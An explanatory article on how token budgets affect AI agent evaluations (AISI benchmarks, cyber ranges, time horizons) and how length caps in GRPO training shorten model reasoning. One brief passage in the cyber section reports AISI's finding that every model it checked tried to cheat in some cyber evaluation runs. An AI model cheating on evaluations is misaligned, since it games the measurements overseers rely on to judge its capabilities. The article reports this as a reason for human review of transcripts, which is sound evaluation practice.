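A single set of long runs can show how success depends on the budget. For each run $i$, the experimenter records the final score $s_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the number of tokens $\kappa_i$ used when the run first reached that score. The curve at a budget of $t$ tokens is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

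$\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if run $i$ succeeds within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. If three of five runs first succeed after 400,000, 2 million and 9 million tokens, and the other two never do, the success rate is 20 percent with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40 percent with 5 million and 60 percent with 10 million.

The curve can't fall, because a success still counts even if the agent later replaces the right answer with a wrong one. It also assumes that the agent doesn't know its budget, as with a silent cutoff on a single answer. In a July 2026 note, however, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored. This requires separate runs at each budget.

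### The AISI study

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots these curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Its main experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026.

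The agents worked on five benchmarks. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro contains real software problems, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and a second model grades the agents' responses against criteria written by doctors. The researchers used its hard subset. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains specialist questions from many fields, and the researchers removed the multiple-choice ones so that agents could not guess from the options.

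Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with oracle feedback, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. Agents could submit up to 999 answers in a run. Without feedback, the software replied only "Your answer has been saved", and the agent went on working. With oracle feedback, the software told the agent whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the run. A separate check stopped agents that submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Compaction began at 130,000 tokens.

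The other two benchmarks came from AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, which used a similar setup with feedback only. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent breaks into a small system to find a hidden string. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

For the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their largest budget with success at the budget other evaluators typically use. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

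| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

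Typical budgets therefore understate capability substantially on FrontierMath and HLE but hardly at all on HealthBench, where every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Gains varied greatly between models, with spreads of 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 10.4 on HLE. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each one counted for more than 8 points, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

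The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the token budget grew by only 37 percent. Relative to its size, that increase helped almost as much as the tenfold increase on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget had little effect.

*More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 post on this work, reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks. This differs from the table because the post measures the gain from 1 million tokens, while the table measures it from the most generous budget in common use. Public TerminalBench runs limit time, not tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their own agents used in the allowed time and got a range from 932,000 to 7.3 million. The upper figure corresponds to the longest limit for any task, 3.3 hours. The median limit is only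 15 minutes, so for many tasks 1 million tokens may be closer to what a public test allows.

The post's percentages are also probably proportional increases rather than percentage points. It reports a 22 percent gain on HLE with up to 5 million tokens, but the average gain on HLE was 11.9 points, or 15.5 with feedback, even when measured from 64,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, success averaged 65.7 percent at 10 million tokens, so a proportional gain of 25 percent from 1 million tokens would be about 13 points.

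Newer models generally did better at the largest budgets, except on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues divided this progress into reach (how many tasks a model solves at least twice), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many output tokens it needs). Reach improved on all six benchmarks they analysed and reliability on five. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or HLE. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most later ones kept improving as the budget grew, so a small budget would understate the difference between generations.

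### What the extra tokens paid for

A larger budget in this study gave agents more steps, more submissions and more chances to use feedback. Resubmission alone raised success from the first submission to the best by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on HLE. On SWE-Bench Pro, this gain was far larger than the gain from the extra 14 million tokens.

This is possible because the scoring rule counts a run as solved if any of its submissions is right. A user without an answer key would have to pick one submission. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where agents often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores held up because agents there tended to keep correct answers.

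Feedback made the biggest difference on HLE, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. An agent that knows its answer is wrong can drop it and try another. Programmers often get similar feedback from automatic tests, but people asking open research questions usually don't. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded, so the FrontierMath gain should carry over better than the HLE gain to users who can't check answers.

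Each model call was also limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues chose this limit because earlier work had found that HLE accuracy peaks there. A 5-million-token run on HLE was therefore a series of fairly short chains of thought, and its agents typically made many short attempts. The results are good evidence about longer agent runs, but not about what would happen if the model could finish reasoning at each step. A model might solve some problems in one long chain that it could not solve in many short ones.

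For agents, the share of runs that exhaust the token budget corresponds to the truncation rate for single answers. With feedback, that share was 13.2 percent on TerminalBench, 5.0 on FrontierMath, 4.2 on HLE and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. A larger budget could raise success rates by at most that many percentage points. Most other failed runs were stopped with tokens left because the agent kept submitting the same answer. Some of them might have recovered without that stopping rule, so these upper bounds apply only to this setup.

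The same token budget can also be divided among several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues split each benchmark's largest budget into ten equal parts and counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded. On HLE, success rose from 41.7 to 60.6 percent. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newer models did worse because each run had a tenth of the tokens.

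In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested how long one run is worth continuing. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens, counting cached text in full, on 14 open-ended problems such as making a program run faster. They compared the best solutions at different budgets using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Independent fresh starts give a baseline on this scale. If one side makes $n$ attempts and the other makes $m$ of the same kind, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first side has the best one are $n$ to $m$. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gains exactly 400 points. At first, the agents often gained more than that from ten times the tokens, but after the first few compactions they gained no more than that, and often less. On one packing puzzle, three runs sharing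 100 million tokens beat a single long run by 264 points and ten short runs by 355. The single long runs were still improving, so a cap would have hidden real progress, but the agents were gaining less by building on their earlier work than they would have by starting again.

### Cyber tasks that take tens of millions of tokens

AISI first reported the effect of large budgets in cybersecurity, in a March 2026 post titled *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security company Irregular ran some of their private tests with much larger token budgets than usual, and AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, so a 10-million cap would have made those tasks seem beyond the agents' ability. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount,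 and models released from November 2025 onwards gained more than older ones. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

These findings may not apply to all security work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), higher budgets raised success on a set of hacking tasks, but more expensive runs did not reliably do better on a set of defensive tasks.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May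 2026). Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither range has defenders who respond to the attack.

A high score can also come from cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat in some cyber runs, so it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

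The Last Ones fits a broader pattern. In its July post, AISI compared how long tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. The relationship followed a power law, which has the form

$$T = c\,h^{\alpha}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h$ is the human time, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. AISI gives an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If $\alpha$ is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens.

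The post's examples don't fit that exponent. In them, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by 60. The examples multiply them by about a thousand, which implies an exponent well above 1. AISI may have fitted human time as a function of tokens, in which case the exponent in the formula above would be between 1.0 and 1.4, which is closer but still too low for most of the examples. AISI had yet to publish the detailed analysis, so the direction of the relationship is better supported than its slope.

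The data may also understate how fast token use grows. They include only tasks that at least one agent solved, so they omit tasks that need more tokens than any agent was allowed, and those tasks are likely to be long.

Human time is also a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will use on an individual task. Bai and colleagues compared developers' estimates of task length with the tokens their agents used. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly 7 percent of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Most tasks in this study fell within a fairly narrow range of lengths, while the AISI comparison includes both very short and very long tasks, so a strong overall trend can coexist with a weak one among tasks of similar length.

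The trend is enough to explain why a fixed budget affects long tasks first. With a budget of $B$ tokens, the longest task an agent could typically finish is $(B/c)^{1/\alpha}$, however capable it is. Short tasks need far fewer tokens, so their scores barely change when the budget does. A benchmark of mostly short tasks can therefore look unaffected by its cap even when the cap causes agents to fail its few long tasks.

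### How the budget changes a time horizon

A time horizon turns success rates into a task length. An evaluator estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The usual curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\ln h)}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the model's results. The 80 percent horizon is the value of $h$ at which this probability is 0.8, which works out as $e^{(a - \ln 4)/b}$. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task. A run that hits the budget counts as a failure, and since this happens mostly on long tasks, a tight cap makes the curve fall too early.

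When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14, and that of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Lyptus Research found a similar effect on the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, which rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

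These increases are large, but proportionally smaller than the increase in budget. If $\alpha$ were 1 and agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, 20 times the budget would give 20 times the horizon. The best models' horizon grew only sevenfold, so either token use rises faster than task length or the models also fail long tasks for other reasons.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested and depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

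The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, also at 2.5 million tokens, covered an older set of models, so comparing it with the 40-day figure mixes the effect of the budget with faster recent progress.

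A larger budget makes the trend steeper only if newer models gain proportionally more from it. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 15 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and 30 minutes at 50 million, and a model released a year later has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours at the same budgets. The horizon doubled three times at the smaller budget and 4.8 times at the larger one, which is 60 percent faster. If the older model's horizon had also grown sevenfold with the larger budget, the two trends would be equally steep, and the cap would have made both models look weaker without distorting the rate of progress.

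Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If cyber tasks behave the same way, a small change in an older model's success rate could greatly change its estimated horizon, and therefore the estimated trend.

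### Why AISI keeps a low cap

AISI caps its time-horizon runs at 2.5 million tokens, although it knows this understates what models can do. It keeps the cap because without it the best models solve nearly everything in the suite, and a horizon can't be calculated unless the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fixed budget also keeps new results comparable with old ones. In its note, METR also gives separating scores as a reason to fix spending, and adds that a single budget is enough when the curve flattens early.

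The argument is sound for comparing models, though the cap was already becoming less useful in May. Even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Longer tasks would fix this better than a tighter cap, which would increasingly measure how few tokens a model needs.

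Token efficiency affects the trend measured under a cap. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on tasks each could solve. A more efficient model can complete more tasks within the cap of 2.5 million tokens even if it can't solve any harder ones. A cap can therefore overstate progress in ability as well as understate it, although in AISI's data the understatement was larger.

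Readers often can't tell what token budget was used to get a published score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources for the seven benchmarks, including company reports and leaderboards, and found no token budget in 42 of them.

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), matches between open-weight models and earlier closed ones held when the token budget grew on similar tasks, but not when the tasks became much longer. At 2.5 million tokens per task, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5. The same pairs matched at 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks. On The Last Ones, which tested these longer tasks with up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell behind Sonnet 4.5.

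## Models trained under a length cap

Removing the length cap after training may not undo its effects, because they are stored in the model's weights. The size of these effects depends partly on how the training method scores unfinished answers.

### How GRPO scores an answer

Researchers call training on problems with checkable answers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The mark on an answer is a poor guide to how much the model should change. A correct answer to a problem that the model always solves carries little information, while a correct answer to one it usually fails carries a lot. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR method, therefore compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*,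 give the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. (In practice, a tiny constant in $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.) Leaving out some safeguards that limit the size of each step, the update to the weights is then

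$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $o_i$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that most raises a token's probability. A positive advantage makes the tokens in that answer more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. This includes the marker that ends the answer, so GRPO can change when a model stops as well as what it writes.

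If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. A very tight cap alone can cause this. In one exercise in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to common failures in this kind of training, a 256-token cap cut off every attempt, so none earned the reward for a correct answer. With a 1,024-token cap, only about 3 percent of attempts were cut off and the model began to learn. Less extreme caps also weaken the signal. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of finishing with the right answer, only about a third of groups of eight contain a success.

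This failure is at least easy to notice, because the reward stays flat. When only some attempts finish, the reward rises and training appears to work.

### A group of eight answers

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Three are short and correct, two are short and wrong, and three are long and would be correct but hit the cap before finishing. With the cap, three of the eight earn a reward, so $\mu = 0.375$ and $\sigma = 0.484$. Without it, six do, so $\mu = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.433$.

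| Answers | Advantage with the cap | Advantage without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Three short and correct | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| Two short and wrong | −0.77 | −1.73 |
| Three long, correct if finished | −0.77 | +0.58 |

With the cap, the update treats the long answers the same as the wrong ones and more than doubles the reinforcement of the short correct ones. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the total for the long answers shows whether the group pushes the model towards longer or shorter answers. That total is +1.73 without the cap and −2.32 with it. The same eight responses therefore train the model to write longer answers without the cap and shorter ones with it, although neither reward includes a length term. With the cap, the next group then comes from a model that already favours short answers slightly more.

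The cap does this only if it cuts off answers that would have been right. If the three long attempts would have ended in wrong answers, their reward would have been zero even without the cap. In practice, the cap can cut off many correct answers. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on their main set of training problems before any training. It got 77 percent right with 64,000 tokens, but finished only 21 percent of its answers within 8,000. At least 56 percent of its attempts were therefore correct answers that would count as failures under an 8,000-token cap.

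*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) also reports that training in a short window pushes a model toward shorter answers. The model was trained with plain GRPO and rewarded only for correctness, but its answers became about as short as those from methods designed to shorten reasoning, or shorter. Its accuracy became erratic and declined later in training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that look up information, with a cap of 8,192 tokens per attempt. All the agents shortened their attempts early on, mainly by searching less often. The agents whose attempts stayed short were trained with a reward that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. This fits the explanation, because a finished wrong answer can earn partial credit, whereas under all-or-nothing marking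 it scores zero, the same as an unfinished one. The evidence is correlational, and the starting model may already have tended to search little.

### Budget internalization

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested what happens when a model trained this way is allowed to reason for longer. They trained three small models (Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B) on competition mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection. They trained Qwen with caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the other two with caps of 1,000 and 2,000. They ran each of the six combinations of model and cap with three random seeds, for 300 updates of 256 attempts each. They then tested the trained models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, sampling three answers to each problem.

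The table gives Qwen's accuracy under different test limits, averaged over the three seeds, and the starting model's truncation rate.

| Test limit (tokens) | Starting model | Trained at 4,000 | Trained at 8,000 | Starting model's truncation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 17.2% | 1.3% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% | 100% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% | 95% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% | 67% |
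| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 33% |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 7% |

The model trained under a 4,000-token cap scores 34.8 points higher than the starting model when both are tested at that cap, but 30.2 points lower when both are allowed 64,000 tokens. At the higher limit, it averages only 5,000 tokens per answer, compared with 27,300 for the starting model. It still scores higher than the starting model at 16,000 tokens, four times the training cap, so a test at that limit would also suggest that training had helped.

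The other models followed the same pattern. The largest test limit was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others.

| Model and training cap | Change at the training cap | Change at the largest limit | Average length at the largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 | +34.8 points | −30.2 points | 27,300 → 5,000 |
| Qwen, 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27,300 → 6,200 |
| Gemma, 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,900 → 1,100 |
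| Gemma, 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,900 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron, 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,100 → 1,000 |
| Nemotron, 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,100 → 2,000 |

All 18 training runs produced both the gain and the loss, whether the researchers used the version that did best in validation or the last one. In every model, the loss was smaller with the higher cap. The starting model overtook the trained one between two and eight times the training cap, so testing at double the cap would have missed the reversal in all six cases.

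The result doesn't depend on training with mathematics. The researchers repeated the experiment, with one seed per model, on Reasoning Gym, a set of 104 kinds of computer-generated puzzles and exercises. Qwen gained 31.1 points on AIME at its 4,000-token cap and lost 25.0 at 64,000. Gemma gained 21.7 and lost 15.0. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its cap and still lost 10.6 at 16,000 tokens, so a model can get worse at longer lengths without improving much at its cap.

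### Smaller losses in science and code

The models trained on mathematics lost less on other subjects. On GPQA Diamond, with a 64,000-token limit, Qwen scored 9.1 points below the starting model after training with a 4,000-token cap and 2.2 points below after training with an 8,000-token cap. Gemma lost about 1 point at its largest limit, and Nemotron gained 1 to 4. The 8,000-token cap also shortened Qwen's average answer from 11,150 tokens to 4,560, and many users would accept a 2-point loss for that reduction.

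On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests, the two Qwen models lost 9.0 and 1.0 points. The 1.0-point loss is probably an underestimate, because the starting model left 45 percent of its answers unfinished and its score of 44.4 percent is therefore only a minimum. When the researchers forced an answer from those unfinished attempts, it scored 54.3 percent. The model trained at 8,000 tokens scored 43.4 percent and finished all its answers, so forcing could not have helped it, and its loss becomes about 11 points. The small loss on GPQA is more reliable because the starting model finished all its answers there.

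Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need less extended reasoning than AIME, so the starting model wastes some of its extra tokens. That may be right for GPQA, but on LiveCodeBench the starting model was still improving when it reached the limit.

### What the forced answers show

If the starting model never finishes within 4,000 tokens, a trained model can easily beat it at that cap. Part of the gain from training could therefore come from learning to answer in time rather than from better reasoning. Forcing an answer at the cap helps separate the two, because the untrained model then gives an answer too.

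On GPQA, forcing an answer after 4,000 tokens raised the starting model from about 4 percent to 60.3 percent, close to the 67.2 percent of the model trained at that cap. Most of the apparent gain of more than 60 points therefore came from producing an answer. On AIME, forcing an answer raised the starting model only to 9.4 percent, far below the trained model's 35.9 percent, so training had also taught the model to make more progress in the same number of tokens. LiveCodeBench fell in between, with 20 percent for forced answers and 31 percent for the trained model.

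The researchers also tried to lengthen the trained model's reasoning by adding "Wait" up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, this did not improve accuracy on AIME, but raised it by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training compresses the reasoning itself rather than only teaching the model to stop early.

The stretching test supports that conclusion only weakly. It added about 2,600 tokens to answers that averaged 5,000 on AIME. The starting model scored only 7.8 percent with 8,000 tokens, and most of its correct answers took far more, so the test never reached the lengths at which the trained model had fallen behind. The ability to reason at length could still be present in the trained model's weights, even if adding a few words doesn't bring it out.

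Telling the model its limit does not solve the problem either. In separate runs, the researchers trained Qwen with the limit written at the start of its reasoning, so that it could in principle learn to be brief only when told to. When they left the statement out and allowed 64,000 tokens, the model trained with a stated limit of 4,000 tokens scored 52.2 percent on AIME, and the one trained with a stated limit of 16,000 scored 65.0 percent. The starting model scored 76.1 percent.

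### Which part of training does the damage

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues retrained Qwen with an 8,000-token cap, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They also tried fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The table shows the change in AIME accuracy from the starting model, which scored 9.2 percent at 8,000 tokens and 78.8 percent at 64,000 in these tests.

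| Training procedure | Change at 8,000 tokens | Change at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +41.3 points | −22.3 points |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Unfinished answers left out of the update | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Penalty near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Forced answers during training | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| No weighting by answer length | +39.3 | −23.1 |
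| Weak pull towards the starting model | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Stronger pull towards the starting model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short answers | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on artificially cut answers | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Each row comes from a single training run, and most of the underlying scores have a margin of error of 8 to 11 points, so the differences between the losses of 19 and 24 points mean little. The much smaller losses are more informative.

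The three problem sets differ in how often answers hit the cap. Before training, Qwen failed to finish within 8,000 tokens on 24 percent of its GSM8K answers, 79 percent of its DeepScaleR answers and 99 percent of its Nemotron answers. Training on GSM8K did the least damage, as expected if truncation causes the damage. But Qwen already solved 92 percent of GSM8K with a generous limit, so it had less to learn there and training would likely change it less anyway, which means the comparison can't fully separate the effect of truncation from that of difficulty.

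One way to protect long answers is to drop every unfinished attempt from the update, a technique called loss masking. If the damage came only from the negative advantages of those attempts, masking should have repaired it, and it barely did. In the group of eight, masking removes the three scores of −0.77 for the long answers, but the only answers left to reinforce are still the short ones. A penalty that grows as an answer approaches the cap pushes in the wrong direction and, if anything, made the loss worse. (Length penalties may also affect how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning.)

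Forcing an answer at the cap addresses the problem more directly, because a long attempt can earn a reward for what it has worked out by then. This removed nearly all the loss, but also all the gain. The test at 8,000 tokens somewhat disadvantaged the method, because the model had been trained to reason until interrupted and then answer, whereas the test didn't interrupt it and counted unfinished answers as wrong. A test with forced answers would show whether the model had learned to use its 8,000 tokens better.

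GRPO's division by answer length was another possible cause. GRPO spreads each answer's advantage evenly over its tokens, so each token in a correct 2,000-token answer gets four times the weight of a token in a correct 8,000-token answer. Dr.GRPO, a variant that divides by the same fixed number for every answer, gave almost the same result as standard GRPO, which rules out this bias as the main cause.

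Researchers can also keep a model close to the starting model by penalizing the difference between their token probabilities, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A weak penalty had no visible effect. One ten times stronger protected the old behaviour by limiting how much the model learned. It cut the loss from 22.3 points to 8.6, but also cut the gain nearly in half.

Two fine-tuning experiments tested whether the effect requires reinforcement learning. Both trained Qwen on its own correct answers, with reasoning of no more than about 4,000 tokens. In one, the reasoning had ended naturally. In the other, the researchers cut off longer reasoning at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept it if it was correct. Training on the cut-off examples produced the largest loss in the study, so fine-tuning can cause this damage without reinforcement learning. The model appears to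 learn to stop mid-argument from examples that do.

Zavidnyi and colleagues' conclusion that naturally short answers are harmless and truncation is the problem has two weaknesses. First, the model trained on naturally short answers scored about the same as the starting model at every limit, so this training may have changed very little. Second, the naturally short and truncated answers probably came from different problems, since the problems Qwen finishes quickly tend to be easier.

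The masking result also fits their explanation poorly. With masking, the model never learned from unfinished answers and was not penalized for them, yet it lost 19 points. The successful answers it learned from had all ended naturally within the cap. Repetition may explain the drop. After each update, GRPO draws new answers from the updated model, so a slight preference for short ones can build up over 300 rounds, while the fine-tuning runs apparently selected their examples once, from the original model. The study did not test this directly.

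No procedure kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the starting model's accuracy at 64,000. The evidence is also limited because all three models are small, most of the training and testing used mathematics, and only the main AIME comparison had three seeds. The caps were severe, roughly a seventh to a third of the average length the models used when they had room. A cap that cuts off 5 percent of attempts should have a much weaker effect, though these experiments don't measure how much weaker.

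### When the cap comes early

Some developers start training with a tight cap and raise it later, which saves computation while the model is still learning the basics. Whether this works depends on how much of the damage from the tight cap can be repaired by later training.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that starting training with a tight output limit made coding models' answers shorter and less varied, and that accuracy remained lower after the researchers raised the limit. The damage was greater when the first limit was tighter or stayed in place longer, and past a certain point, raising it brought very little recovery. Variety may matter because GRPO can reinforce only what the model tries, so a model that has stopped producing long solutions can't be rewarded for them, even under a higher limit. The paper shows the effect in training curves but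 doesn't give a figure for its size.

In the same study, a cap did no such harm to a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Before training, the model scored 34.1 percent on LiveCodeBench with 4,000 tokens and 34.7 percent with 8,000, so the smaller limit barely lowered its score. After training at 4,000 tokens with the researchers' own version of GRPO, it scored 37.7 and 38.7 percent, so the gain held when the limit was doubled. That version masks some unfinished answers, chosen at random from those that are not stuck repeating themselves. Masking all of them made performance rise quickly at first and then fall sharply.

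Other developers report good results from starting with a short cap. *R-Horizon* (2025) trained a model in stages with caps of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, raising the cap whenever progress levelled off, and the model improved substantially on AIME. In the last stage, answers grew much longer but accuracy rose little. Either the model had reached its ceiling or the early stages had restricted what it could learn, and only a comparison run at 32,000 tokens from the beginning could show which. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that gradually widening the window worked well and cost less for its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor. The larger model used a single window of 64,000 tokens throughout, to cut off fewer attempts.

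Hammoud and colleagues tried the reverse order, tightening the budget as training went on. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a token budget and rewarded it for correct answers and for staying close to the budget. The model scored 86.2 percent on GSM8K when the budget shrank gradually from 256 tokens to 87, and 82.7 percent, at nearly the same average length, when the budget was 87 tokens from the start. The answers in this experiment are very short, and the model was not a reasoning model before this training. Still, the result fits the coding study, since the model did better when it could find a solution before having to compress it.

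### Why models stop improving past their training length

The losses described so far are relative to the starting model, but a developer may also want the trained model to keep improving when it gets more tokens than it had in training. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that most open reasoning models did this poorly. On AIME 2025, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought almost no improvement, although 32,000 was only about 1.5 to 2 times the models' training lengths.

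Their explanation starts from a simple model of reasoning as repeated guessing. The model tries an answer, checks it, and tries again if it is wrong. If each try fails with probability $p$, the tries are independent and the checking is perfect, the chance of success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - p^k$$

Training can raise the success rate by making each try less likely to fail, which lowers $p$, or by teaching the model to keep trying, which raises $k$. A tight cap leaves only the first option. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and the cap allows five tries, so the model succeeds 41 percent of the time. If training lowers $p$ to 0.8, success under the cap rises to 67 percent. With a limit that allows 20 tries, the untrained model succeeds 88 percent of the time, but the trained model stays at 67 percent if it has learned to stop after five. Real reasoning is messier, but these invented numbers reproduce the reversal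 in the AIME results.

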